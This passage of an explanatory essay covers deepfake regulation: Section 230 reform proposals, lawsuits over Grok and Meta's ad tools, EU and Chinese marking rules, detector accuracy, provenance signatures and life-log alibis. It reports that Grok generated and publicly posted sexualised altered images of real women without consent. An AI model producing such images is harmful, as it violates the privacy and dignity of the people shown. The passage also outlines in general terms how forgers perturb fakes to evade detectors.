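The copyright exemption seems to affect how platforms behave. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Li Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-made nude images on X, then reported half as copyright violations and half under X's rule against nudity without consent. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within about a day, but none of the others in three weeks. This was a small test of one platform, but it supports Chesney and Citron's view that platforms act faster when they could be liable. Their critics can also cite it, because copyright law is the standard example of a rule that leads platforms to remove too much.

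### Immunity for platforms that take reasonable steps

In *The Internet Will Not Break* (2017), Citron and Benjamin Wittes proposed that a platform should keep its protection under Section 230(c)(1) only if it can show that it has taken "reasonable steps" to prevent illegal uses of its service. Chesney and Citron later applied this proposal to deepfakes.

If the teacher sued under this rule, the platform would first have to describe its precautions. If the judge found them reasonable, the case would end, as it would today. If not, the teacher could treat the platform as a publisher, but she would still have to prove defamation. Citron told a House committee in October 2019 that courts should judge a platform's practices as a whole rather than its handling of a single post. The teacher could therefore lose to a generally careful platform that had handled her complaint badly.

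What counts as reasonable would depend on the platform. A social network with millions of posts a day can't answer every complaint within a day or two, but it may be able to block copies of material that a court or moderator has already found illegal. The duty would also grow as technology improved. Platforms would have no duty to detect deepfakes until there was a reliable way to do it, so at first the rule would mostly affect how they respond to complaints.

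Chesney and Citron acknowledged that platforms might remove too much, or close, if they feared huge damages under an unclear standard. They suggested four safeguards:

- The change would expire unless Congress renewed it. In the meantime, platforms would have to report what they removed, how often, and how much of the work they had automated.
- The law would cap damages.
- A federal law would deter frivolous suits meant to silence lawful speech.
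- A victim would have to notify the platform before suing and give it time to respond.

Caps on damages alone would not be enough. Suppose a post earns a platform ten cents, and keeping it carries a one-in-100,000 chance of a $1 million judgment. The expected cost of keeping it is $10. A $50,000 cap lowers this to 50 cents, which is still five times what the post earns. Requiring notice should help more, because platforms would risk liability only for posts that someone had reported. But people can also report a true video that embarrasses them, and platforms would have the same reason to delete it without checking as they do under the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

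Legal costs are a further problem. Today a judge can often dismiss a case like the teacher's after reading her complaint, because it is clear that a user made the video. If protection depended on whether the platform's precautions were reasonable, the judge might need internal documents and expert witnesses, and even a platform that deserved protection could spend a lot of money proving it.

### The experience of FOSTA

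In 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, an exception to Section 230 that lets victims and state attorneys general sue platforms that knowingly assist, support or facilitate sex trafficking. Within days of the Senate vote, Craigslist closed its personal ads, which most users had used to look for dates, and said it could not take the risk. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that prosecutors had used the law's new criminal offence only once.

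This looks like a large loss of lawful speech for very little enforcement, although the audit could not count any traffickers the law deterred. Some critics also expected FOSTA to reduce filtering, because a platform that looks for trafficking may acquire the knowledge that makes it liable. Chesney and Citron's proposal would avoid that problem, since looking for abuse would count in the platform's favour. It would do little for a website like Craigslist, which might still close a risky section to avoid arguing in court about what was reasonable.

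Franks and Waldman would object that this argument counts the speech that regulation removes but leaves out the speech that abuse silences. In the 2016 survey they cite, lesbian, gay and bisexual people were more than seven times as likely as heterosexuals to report that someone had threatened to release intimate images of them. Nobody has measured both losses on the same scale. As with other legal limits, the case for liability is weaker for political fakes than for sexual ones, since moderators can easily confuse a political fake with satire or with real footage that a politician has denied.

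### What became of the proposal

Citron's later proposals are narrower. In *How to Fix Section 230* (2023), she proposes denying protection to sites that deliberately encourage or solicit intimate privacy violations, cyberstalking or harassment. Other platforms would owe a duty of care covering those kinds of abuse, not every illegal use.

On 1 December 2025, Jake Auchincloss, a Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, introduced a House bill based on a similar idea, the *Deepfake Liability Act* (2025). It would add a duty of care to Section 230(c)(1). In a statement published by Rep. Auchincloss's office (2025), Citron said the bill would require platforms to "prevent, investigate, and remove" cyberstalking, intimate images shared without consent, and digital forgeries. Deseret News' *Reps. Maloy and Auchincloss introduce Deepfake Liability Act* (2025) explains that the bill builds on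 the notice and removal system of the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Maloy told KSL in *Maloy's bipartisan bill aims to curb nonconsensual deepfake pornography* that platforms currently "don't have any reason to do enough".

Despite its name, the bill covers cyberstalking and intimate privacy, so it would probably not apply to a fake of a senator taking a bribe. It would also not cover the fake of the teacher unless that fake was part of a harassment campaign. This narrower scope makes the bill easier to defend than the 2019 proposal, but it leaves out the attempt to use platform liability to protect elections.

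Others in Congress want to repeal Section 230 entirely. The *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), which five Republican and five Democratic senators introduced that same month, would repeal it two years after enactment. Sen. Durbin's office, in *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025), says this would let people harmed online sue tech companies. Repeal would also remove the protection for good-faith filtering, so the problem Prodigy faced in 1995 could return. Neither bill has become law.

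Courts have changed platform liability more than Congress has. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. The case is one of thousands of lawsuits alleging that social media companies designed addictive products for children. Meta wanted to appeal immediately after a trial judge refused to dismiss some of the claims, but the Ninth Circuit told it to wait for a final judgment.

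In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Sophia Cope (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that platforms will face longer and costlier suits over their users' speech. Cope is right about the cost when a trial judge makes a mistake. But platforms can still ask the judge to dismiss a case at the start, and the teacher's case would probably end there.

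Suits over a product's design have been more successful. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts held that Section 230 did not block the state's claims about features of Instagram, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims*. This does not help the teacher much, because she was hurt by the video itself, not the platform's design.

### When the platform makes the fake

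Section 230 protects a company only from claims about information that "another" provider supplied. In 2019 this limit was easy to apply, because users made deepfakes with separate software and then uploaded them. But when a user on X has Grok undress a woman in a photograph, the company's own system creates and posts the picture.

A company that helps create something is also a provider of it, and most of a generated picture comes from the model, because the user may have typed only a few words. Companies can still argue that an image generator is a neutral tool, like a video editor, and that the user is responsible for the result.

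A ruling about advertisements favours the second argument. In *Bouck v. Meta*, people who lost money in a share scam alleged that Meta's AI tools had written text and made images for the scammers' ads. In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg held that Section 230 did not protect Meta if this was true. Under the ruling, if a scammer asked for an ad promising huge weekly returns and the tool added new false claims, those claims were Meta's own. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that, on one reading, any new material from a model would fall outside Section 230.

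The same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a related case about scam ads that used people's likenesses in fake endorsements. The plaintiffs complained only that Meta's software had promoted the ads. Seeborg treated that promotion as spreading someone else's content, which Section 230 protects. After these two rulings, a victim's case may depend on whose software made the fake.

Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, think it matters that Seeborg described Meta as a possible creator of the ads, not just a contributor. Someone who helps another person break the law is usually liable only if they knew about it, but a creator can sometimes be liable without knowing. However, Seeborg assumed for the ruling that the plaintiffs' account was true, and the ruling does not bind other judges. He dismissed the case in June because federal securities law barred it.

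The lawsuits over Grok could test the question more directly. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a South Carolina woman who posted a fully clothed photograph of herself and found the next day that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. She sued in January 2026. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that much of the argument since then has been about whether to move the case to Texas and whether the plaintiffs can stay anonymous. Another woman's suit over Grok's nude images was being transferred from New York to Texas in July, according to *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (Mealey's, 2026).

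Virginia and Oregon sued X and SpaceX, which now owns Grok, on 23 November 2026. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that both states accuse the companies of misleading consumers about their safeguards. This claim may be a good way around Section 230, because a company's promises about its product are its own statements. Penalties could reach $2,500 per wilful violation in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon. X's safety team replied that users had deliberately evaded the safeguards.

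An expert quoted by Fortune (2025) said that Section 230 "almost certainly" does not cover AI-generated content, and noted that the chatbot company Character.AI had not used it as a defence when sued. That seems the better reading of the statute. A 2023 bill by Senator Josh Hawley would have made the exclusion explicit, as would the Deepfake Liability Act, according to the Free Speech Coalition's *Deepfake Liability Act*. In September 2026, xAI failed for a second time to suspend Minnesota's nudification ban, partly because it had waited almost three months to sue, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026).

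### California's duty to remove election fakes

California tried to make platforms responsible for political deepfakes with AB 2655, a companion to the law that Christopher Kohls challenged. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove certain deceptive election content within 72 hours of a report, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. This content included fakes that showed candidates saying things they had not said, if the fakes were "reasonably likely" to harm the candidates' reputations or chances of winning.

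At a hearing on 5 August 2025, California argued that its law was not aimed at platforms as publishers. Judge John Mendez disagreed, saying the law punished platforms for something they were "clearly protected" from being punished for, according to Courthouse News' *Federal judge rebukes California laws targeting misinformation* (2025). X's lawyer pointed out that nobody had accused X of creating the videos.

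The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) bars the state from enforcing any part of AB 2655 against X or the video platform Rumble. The order does not protect other platforms, and Judge Mendez did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment. California appealed. In its brief for Rumble, Alliance Defending Freedom (2026) argues that the law encourages platforms to over-censor. Cahill (2026), the law firm representing X, says eleven outside briefs support the challengers.

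Section 230 overrides state laws that conflict with it, but Congress can create exceptions, as it did for sex trafficking. A federal version of AB 2655 could therefore avoid the problem that defeated California's law. It would still face a First Amendment challenge, probably a difficult one, because someone would have to decide within three days whether a political video was deceptive. Candidates and their supporters would also have a strong incentive to report videos that hurt them.

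X had less success with a similar argument in Minnesota, where Judge Laura Provinzino disagreed with its claim about Section 230, according to FindLaw. FindLaw reports that Minnesota's ban exposes users who spread fakes to criminal charges, but not the platform. AB 2655, by contrast, regulated platforms directly.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, is closer to what Chesney and Citron wanted. A platform is not liable for illegal material that it doesn't know about, but once it knows, it must act quickly or lose that protection. A person shown in a deepfake can send the platform a notice explaining why the video is illegal. The platform must consider the notice and, if it removes the video, explain why to the user who posted it. That user can then appeal to the platform and afterwards to an independent dispute body. Platforms must also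 suspend the processing of notices from people who frequently send clearly unfounded ones.

The Digital Services Act allows appeals against wrongful removal and penalizes abuse of the system, two protections that the TAKE IT DOWN Act lacks. It also separates liability for a single post from the platform's general duties. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they create, including risks to elections, and take reasonable measures to reduce them. The law lists marking deepfakes as one such measure. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

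The EU's Digital Services Act doesn't make deepfakes illegal. Other European or national laws determine what is illegal, and a misleading political video may break none of them. The Act's duties for the largest platforms took effect about a month before the Slovak election of 2023, but the recording of Michal Šimečka still spread.

The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, its first fine under the Act. The violations concerned X's blue check marks, its advertising records and researchers' access to data, not deepfakes. In January 2026 the Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's image tools.

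### The platforms' own rules

Chesney and Citron emphasized the platforms' own rules because the First Amendment does not limit private companies, which can therefore restrict far more speech than a government can. They wanted platforms to state clearly what they prohibit, tell users when they remove a fake, and give them a real chance to appeal, because a platform that removes a video by mistake suppresses true information.

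The Pelosi video of May 2019 showed how unprepared the companies were. YouTube removed it. Facebook, which had no rule requiring posts to be true, left it up with links to fact-checks and showed it to fewer people. The compromise was defensible, but Facebook had to explain it during the scandal instead of pointing to a rule.

On 6 January 2020, Facebook announced that it would remove videos that had been created or altered with machine learning and were likely to mislead an average person into thinking that someone had said words they never said. The rule exempted parody, satire, and videos edited only to omit words or change their order.

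Facebook's rule targeted the technology that worried people in 2019, and it missed many of the fakes that caused trouble. It would not have applied to the Pelosi video, which was slowed down without machine learning, or to the Slovak recording, which was audio. The rule also covered only speech, so a fake video of a politician silently taking a bribe could stay up.

Meta's Oversight Board, a body the company set up to review its decisions on posts, reached much the same conclusion in February 2024. It reviewed a video that used real footage of Joe Biden, edited so that he seemed to touch his adult granddaughter inappropriately. The board agreed that the video did not break the rule, but called the rule "incoherent" and asked Meta to focus on the harm a fake could cause, regardless of how it was made. It also recommended labeling fakes instead of removing them when they broke no other rule.

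Other large platforms wrote broader rules, and most have since moved towards labels:

| Platform | Rule in 2020 | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | Remove AI videos that falsely show someone speaking | Since July 2024, label most AI fakes and remove those that break another rule |
| Twitter, now X | Label deceptive fakes, and remove those likely to cause serious harm | Still prohibits harmful deceptive fakes, but relies heavily on notes written by users |
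| YouTube | Remove doctored videos that mislead viewers and risk serious harm | Since 2024, creators must disclose realistic AI content |
| TikTok | Prohibit misleading synthetic media | Since 2023, users must label realistic AI scenes, and fakes of private people are banned |

Labels are easier to reconcile with free speech than removal, since viewers can still see the video, but the experiments on fake confessions showed that labels are also less effective. Meta weakened its system further in January 2025, when it announced that it would replace professional fact-checking in the United States with notes from users. Facebook had limited the spread of the Pelosi video because of fact-checkers' ratings.

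Another weakness of voluntary rules is that a platform's owner can ignore them. In July 2024 Elon Musk shared Kohls's fake Harris ad on X without saying it was a parody. X's rules prohibited deceptive manipulated media, but the post stayed up. Judge Mendez later treated the video as protected satire, so the government could not have ordered its removal, but X could have asked Musk to add a label.

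### How well platforms follow their rules

In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video to eight large platforms to test whether they would label it. The file carried provenance data identifying it as AI-generated, which several of the companies had promised to use. Only YouTube added a notice, and viewers had to click into the video's description to find it.

Indicator, a publication about online deception, ran a larger test the same month. It posted 516 AI-made images and videos on several major platforms, which labelled only about 30% of them. Some of the unlabelled posts were made with the platform company's own AI tools.

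Removal can be just as unreliable. In June 2025 the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up an advertisement in which a fake of the retired Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário promoted an online game. Meta's rules already prohibited such ads, and a user had reported this one. The board found that reviewers often lacked the authority to enforce the rule, and that Meta was probably letting through much similar fraud as a result.

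The two labelling tests probably overstate how well the platforms label fakes. The testers used ordinary commercial tools and did not try to hide where the files came from, but someone trying to pass off a fake as real could remove its provenance data before uploading the file.

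## Detection, proof of origin and recorded alibis

A platform can label or remove only the fakes it recognises, and in 2018 nobody had software that could reliably detect them. *Deep Fakes* quotes Hany Farid, a computer scientist who pioneered software for blocking known images of child abuse. Farid thought tools able to tell real from fake conclusively were "decades away". The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, had set up a contest between methods of making fakes and methods of catching them, but its project manager was doubtful about the prospects for detection. Chesney and Citron also considered two alternatives to detection. Genuine recordings could carry proof of where they came from, or people could record their own lives and use the recordings as alibis.

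### Training a fake against a detector

Farid worried that forgers would build fakes specifically to beat the forensic tools. A generative adversarial network already trains its generator against a kind of detector, called the discriminator. A forger can also train the generator against any published detector.

It is also possible to adjust a finished fake. If $D(x)$ is the detector's estimate that the video $x$ is fake, the forger looks for a change $\delta$ that lowers the estimate but is too small for a viewer to notice:

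$$\min_{\delta} D(x+\delta), \quad \text{changing each pixel by at most } \varepsilon.$$

A forger who has a copy of the detector can calculate how each pixel affects the score, change every pixel slightly to lower the score, and repeat. A forger without a copy can upload many versions to the detector's website and keep whichever scores lowest. The detector's developer could prevent this by restricting access, but then most journalists and voters couldn't use the detector either.

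Many forgers don't need to take this trouble, because detectors also do badly against fakes that nobody designed to beat them.

### Detectors on old and new fakes

Researchers usually report a detector's AUC, which is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake video a higher fakeness score than a randomly chosen real one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% means the detector scores every fake above every real video.

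In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026 to make 2,420 clips of people speaking in public. They tested nine published detectors on these clips and 271 real ones. All nine had been trained on a 2019 collection of altered faces. One detector scored 94.3% on a research set of face swaps and animated faces, but 49.8% on the new clips, no better than chance.

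Political fakes taken from social media are also difficult to detect. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos that had circulated since 2018. The table compares AUC scores for video from these studies and from an evaluation by BitMind, a company that sells detection.

| Test videos | Detector | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Face swaps and animated faces made for research | Best of nine published detectors | 94.3% |
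| Clips from seven recent generators | The same detector | 49.8% |
| Clips from seven recent generators | Best of the nine | 69.7% |
| Political videos from social media | Best academic detector | 73.7% |
| Political videos from social media | Best commercial detector | 78.0% |
| Political videos from social media | GPT-5, a general chatbot model | 85.3% |
| Fakes that circulated in 2024, with real videos | BitMind's detector | 82.2% |

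GPT-5 may lead partly because it can look things up online. That helps with a famous fake that fact-checkers have already exposed, but not with one that appeared an hour ago.

Accuracy figures can make detectors look better than they are. The best commercial tool in the political test classified 77% of the videos correctly, but 81.5% of the videos were fake, so labelling every video fake would have been more accurate. Images were easier to classify. One tool got 93.5% of them right, but its published error rates imply that it wrongly flagged about 4 of the 32 real images as fake.

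Three detectors from a later DARPA programme, Semantic Forensics, did particularly badly. One classified every fake video as real. The programme has ended, and Lin and colleagues suggest that nobody may be updating its tools.

Old training data explains much of the failure. When Shykula and colleagues retrained one detector on clips from a single new generator, it scored at least 93% against three commercial generators it had never seen. But retraining it on clips from a different generator lowered its average score, so it is hard to know in advance which new data will help. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) used better tuning to raise a simple free detector's accuracy on circulating fakes by 18 points to 81%, almost level with the best commercial tool's 82%.

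Detectors are therefore not as far behind as they seemed in 2018, as long as someone keeps paying to retrain them. But a detector that catches most of last month's fakes is still far from the conclusive test Farid had in mind.

### What people can see for themselves

People without software do little better. Shykula and colleagues showed muted, five-second clips to an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. The volunteers recognised 76.0% of the real clips but only 52.6% of the new fakes. They caught 74.5% of the fakes in the research set of face swaps and animated faces.

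The volunteers did worst with clips that a free generator, LTX 2.3, had built from a frame of real video, catching 25.2% of them. They also called 24.0% of the real clips fake, so they were treating LTX's output much like genuine footage. Some detectors caught those clips fairly easily. The volunteers caught 76.5% of the fakes made with xAI's Grok Imagine, but eight of the nine detectors did worse than guessing on them. A newsroom would be wise to use both people and software.

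The experiment understates how well people can usually spot fakes, because the volunteers had no sound and didn't know who had posted the clip. Jeffrey Westling expected viewers to rely on that kind of information.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a much better detector would raise many false alarms on a large platform. In an invented example, a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real videos. A platform runs it on 10,000 videos, of which 1%, or 100, are fake. The detector catches 95 of the fakes, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 real videos. The chance that a flagged video is fake is

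$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.95}{0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 16\%.$$

A stricter setting reduces false alarms but misses more fakes. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, report that BitMind's detector catches 24% of fake videos when limited to flagging 1% of real ones. On the same 10,000 videos, it would catch 24 fakes, miss 76 and flag 99 real videos, so about one alarm in five would be correct. Both authors work for BitMind, so this unflattering figure is more believable.

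The same detector is much more useful to someone who already has a reason to be suspicious. If half the recordings that a newspaper sends for checking are fake, a detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real recordings is right in 95% of its alarms. Chesney and Citron similarly recommended that platforms use software to pick out videos for a person to review, and block a video automatically only if it matched one that somebody had already carefully judged to be fraudulent. In the earlier example, automatic removal would mostly hit real videos, and every false alarm would help a politician who wanted to deny a real recording.

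### How a recording can prove its origin

An honest photographer could avoid much of this by showing where a recording came from. The main standard for such provenance data comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. It works like this:

1. The camera runs the file through a hash function, which produces a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It signs the code with a secret key stored inside the camera and attaches a certificate that identifies the key's owner.
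2. If somebody edits the recording, the editing program adds a signed entry that describes the changes, contains a new code and refers to the earlier version.
3. A viewer's app or a platform recalculates the code, compares it with the signed one and checks that the certificate comes from a trusted source. It can then display the recording's history.

Proof of origin could expose some cheap fakes that detectors miss. If an old video of one riot circulates as footage of another, the signed date of capture would contradict the caption. An editing program would also have recorded that someone slowed down the video of Nancy Pelosi's speech.

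However, Kovalchuk (2026) points out in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* that taking a screenshot, converting a file or just saving it again can break the chain. Many cameras never sign anything, and a platform can discard the provenance data or not show it. Even a valid signature doesn't prove that the events shown are real, since a camera can sign a genuine recording of a screen playing a deepfake. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign a picture it had not taken.

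Invisible watermarks are harder to lose by accident than data attached to a file, because they are part of the picture or sound itself. Google's version, SynthID, makes slight changes that its own software can recognise later, often even after someone has compressed the file. Kovalchuk's point about screenshots applies less to a good watermark. But a watermark identifies a fake only if the company behind the generator added one, so a video without a watermark could be real or come from a generator that doesn't use them.

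### Is the system everywhere yet?

Chesney and Citron thought proof of origin would have limited use until one system was used everywhere. That system would also have to work well enough for the dominant platforms to build it into their screening, and even to require it for posting.

Some made-up numbers show why so much depends on this. Suppose that 1% of videos are fake, that no fake carries a valid camera signature, and that a share $s$ of real videos does. The chance that an unsigned video is fake is then

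$$P(\text{fake} \mid \text{unsigned}) = \frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99(1-s)}.$$

If 1% of videos are fake and no fakes have signatures, the value of a missing signature as evidence depends on how many real videos are signed. When 10% of real videos are signed, only 1.1% of unsigned videos are fake, so a missing signature is almost no evidence of forgery. The share of unsigned videos that are fake rises to 9% when 90% of real videos are signed, and to about 50% when 99% are. Some of the genuine unsigned videos would come from people with old phones, or from witnesses who removed the signature data because they feared being identified.

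Adoption in late 2026 is much wider than in 2019 but still far below this level. Leica, Sony and Nikon have sold cameras that can sign pictures, and Google's Pixel 10 phones sign photographs taken with the built-in camera app. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as Google's partners on AI transparency. Massin is a Google lobbyist, and the list does not show how much of the partners' output carries a mark. The weakest step is the last one, telling viewers about the provenance data. In 2025 The Washington Post found that only one of eight platforms did so for an AI video.

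Chesney and Citron's condition remains unmet, and no large Western platform requires a signature for posting. A signature can still help before everyone uses one, because it provides positive evidence of a genuine recording's origin. A campaign that signs all its videos can show which ones it released.

### Laws that require a mark

In June 2019 Representative Yvette Clarke of New York introduced the DEEPFAKES Accountability Act. It would have required people who made deepfakes to add a watermark and a notice that viewers could see or hear. Anyone who left these out could have faced civil penalties of up to $150,000, or up to five years in prison if they did so to humiliate a person sexually, incite violence or interfere in an election. Companies that made deepfake software would have had to build in a way to add the marks.

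The bill never got out of committee, and neither did the versions Clarke introduced in 2021 and 2023. Committees seldom explain why they ignore a bill, so the reason is uncertain. The obvious objection is that forgers who want to deceive people would ignore the labeling rule and only honest artists would follow it. The penalties could still have given prosecutors an easy charge against a forger they had already caught, since a missing label is simpler to prove than fraud, but they would have been no use against someone anonymous.

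China has gone much further. Rules in force since January 2020 require prominent marks on deepfakes, and broader rules from January 2023 regulate the companies that provide the tools. Since September 2025, services that generate content have had to put a hidden mark in the file's data and, in many cases, add a label that people can notice. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden mark. If they find none but detect traces of AI, they must label the post as suspected AI content.

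China's rules come closer to meeting Chesney and Citron's condition than anything in Europe or the United States, because they require platforms to look for the marks. But labelling suspected fakes depends on detectors, which raise false alarms. The Chinese government can also order platforms to delete genuine recordings that embarrass it, so the labels it requires are a doubtful guide to what is true about politics.

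### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's rules divide duties between the companies that supply AI systems and the people and organisations that use them. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, suppliers must make sure that software can recognise their systems' output as artificial. This also applies to suppliers outside the EU if people use the output in the EU. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must tell viewers that it is artificial by the time they first see it, and a hidden mark does not satisfy this duty.

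| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Professional users must disclose deepfakes, and suppliers must mark the output of new AI systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Suppliers must also mark the output of systems that were on the market before 2 August |

The later date comes from the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and national authorities handle most enforcement.

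Article 50 is less strict about satire than Hawaii's law was. Deepfakes in an obviously satirical, artistic or fictional work must still be disclosed, but in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. A comedian could probably put the notice in the credits or a caption instead of covering the screen.

Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission listed 266 signatories by 18 November, up from about 190 at the end of July. They include Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, though many others are small firms and advertising agencies.

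The largest gap is that private individuals who make a deepfake in a personal capacity and post it on social media have no duty to label it. The deepfake should still carry the tool's hidden mark, but only if the tool's supplier obeyed the law and nobody removed the mark. Kovalchuk adds that foreign governments can ignore the rules, and that the Act has almost no practical reach over someone who runs a modified open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) on their own computers. A forger like the one in Slovakia would have had both options.

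The rules should work better on parties, businesses and broadcasters, which can be identified and fined. Many of the AI ads in the American midterms came from sponsors like these. A European party that ran ads like the Talarico ones would have to disclose the use of AI or risk a fine. It is too early to say how strictly the authorities will enforce this, since the duty to mark the output of older systems began only on 2 December.

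### Life logs as alibis

If nobody can reliably detect fakes and most recordings carry no proof of origin, a person might want a recording of what really happened. Chesney and Citron expected immutable life logs to meet that need as a "profitable new service". Customers would wear devices that also captured their surroundings. A review in Jotwell notes that they predicted the logs without necessarily endorsing them.

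Hash functions could make such a record tamper-proof. If $r_n$ is the recording from hour $n$, the company calculates

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, r_n),$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $h_{n-1}$ is the previous hour's code. Anyone who later changes one hour also changes that hour's code and every code after it. If the company regularly publishes the latest code, for instance on a blockchain (a shared public record), outsiders can check that neither the company nor the customer has rewritten the past. They can't check that the customer was wearing the device, however.

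The company would also need agreements with the big platforms so that it could respond to a fake before the damage was done. *Deep Fakes* predicts that the most likely customers are politicians and celebrities, followed by organisations that require some employees to wear the devices. The article compares this requirement to police forces' use of cameras, first in cars and then on officers.

Michal Šimečka's case shows how complete such a log would have to be. A location record could show he was somewhere else at a given time, but a leaked recording of a private conversation need not have a date. To prove he had never said those words, he would have needed months of continuous sound recordings and someone voters trusted to search them all. Any gap would have looked suspicious. A fake with a definite time and place, such as a bribe in a particular hotel on a particular night, would be much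 easier to disprove.

### Why nobody sells the alibi

No company has built a well-known business on selling alibis against deepfakes, although the necessary technology exists. In 2019 a startup called Amber offered software, intended partly for police body cameras, that calculated codes from a video during recording and stored them on a blockchain. Companies have also sold wearable recorders to consumers. Amazon bought the maker of the Bee wristband in 2025, and Meta bought the maker of the Limitless pendant. The makers marketed both devices as aids for remembering conversations and appointments rather than as alibis. Bee didn't keep the audio after transcribing it, so its records would be poor evidence against a fake recording.

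The forecast was therefore right about the devices but, so far, wrong about why people would buy them. Politicians have good reasons not to want a complete log, since almost everyone says things in private that would look bad in public, and an opponent in a lawsuit could demand the recordings or a hacker could steal them. For most politicians, a true record of every conversation is probably more dangerous than the occasional fake. Chesney and Citron foresaw that few people might be willing to give up so much privacy.

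Phone records, other people's videos and witnesses can also often show where someone was. They are weaker alibis than a full recording, but they cost nothing extra and don't require a politician to record every meeting with colleagues, who might refuse to speak if recorded. Some American states also make it a crime to record a conversation without everyone's consent.

Life logs might spread anyway if enough people had them. Chesney and Citron borrow the law professor Scott Peppet's idea of an "unraveling" of privacy. When people with nothing to hide volunteer their records, others wonder about those who refuse. Some of the refusers then give in, which makes the remaining holdouts look worse. Even people who never gave in would lose privacy, because other people's devices would record them.

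The police would also want access to the company's database. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to get a week or more of a person's phone location records from a phone company. Chesney and Citron thought the same reasoning would probably require a warrant for a life log, which reveals far more. But investigators with a warrant to search a suspect's log for one crime could still come across other offences, including other people's, or embarrassing secrets that gave them leverage over someone who had broken no law.

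A complete life log could help clear an innocent suspect as well as convict a guilty one. Chesney and Citron allow that widespread life logging might do more good than harm if strict laws governed who could see the records. Those laws would matter for today's wearable recorders too, because a recording of a private meeting is just as useful to an investigator if the owner made it only as a memory aid. Keeping the data on the owner's device, encrypted so that the company cannot read it, would remove the central database, but it would also make the record less convincing as an alibi unless the owner regularly published codes that let outsiders check it for changes.
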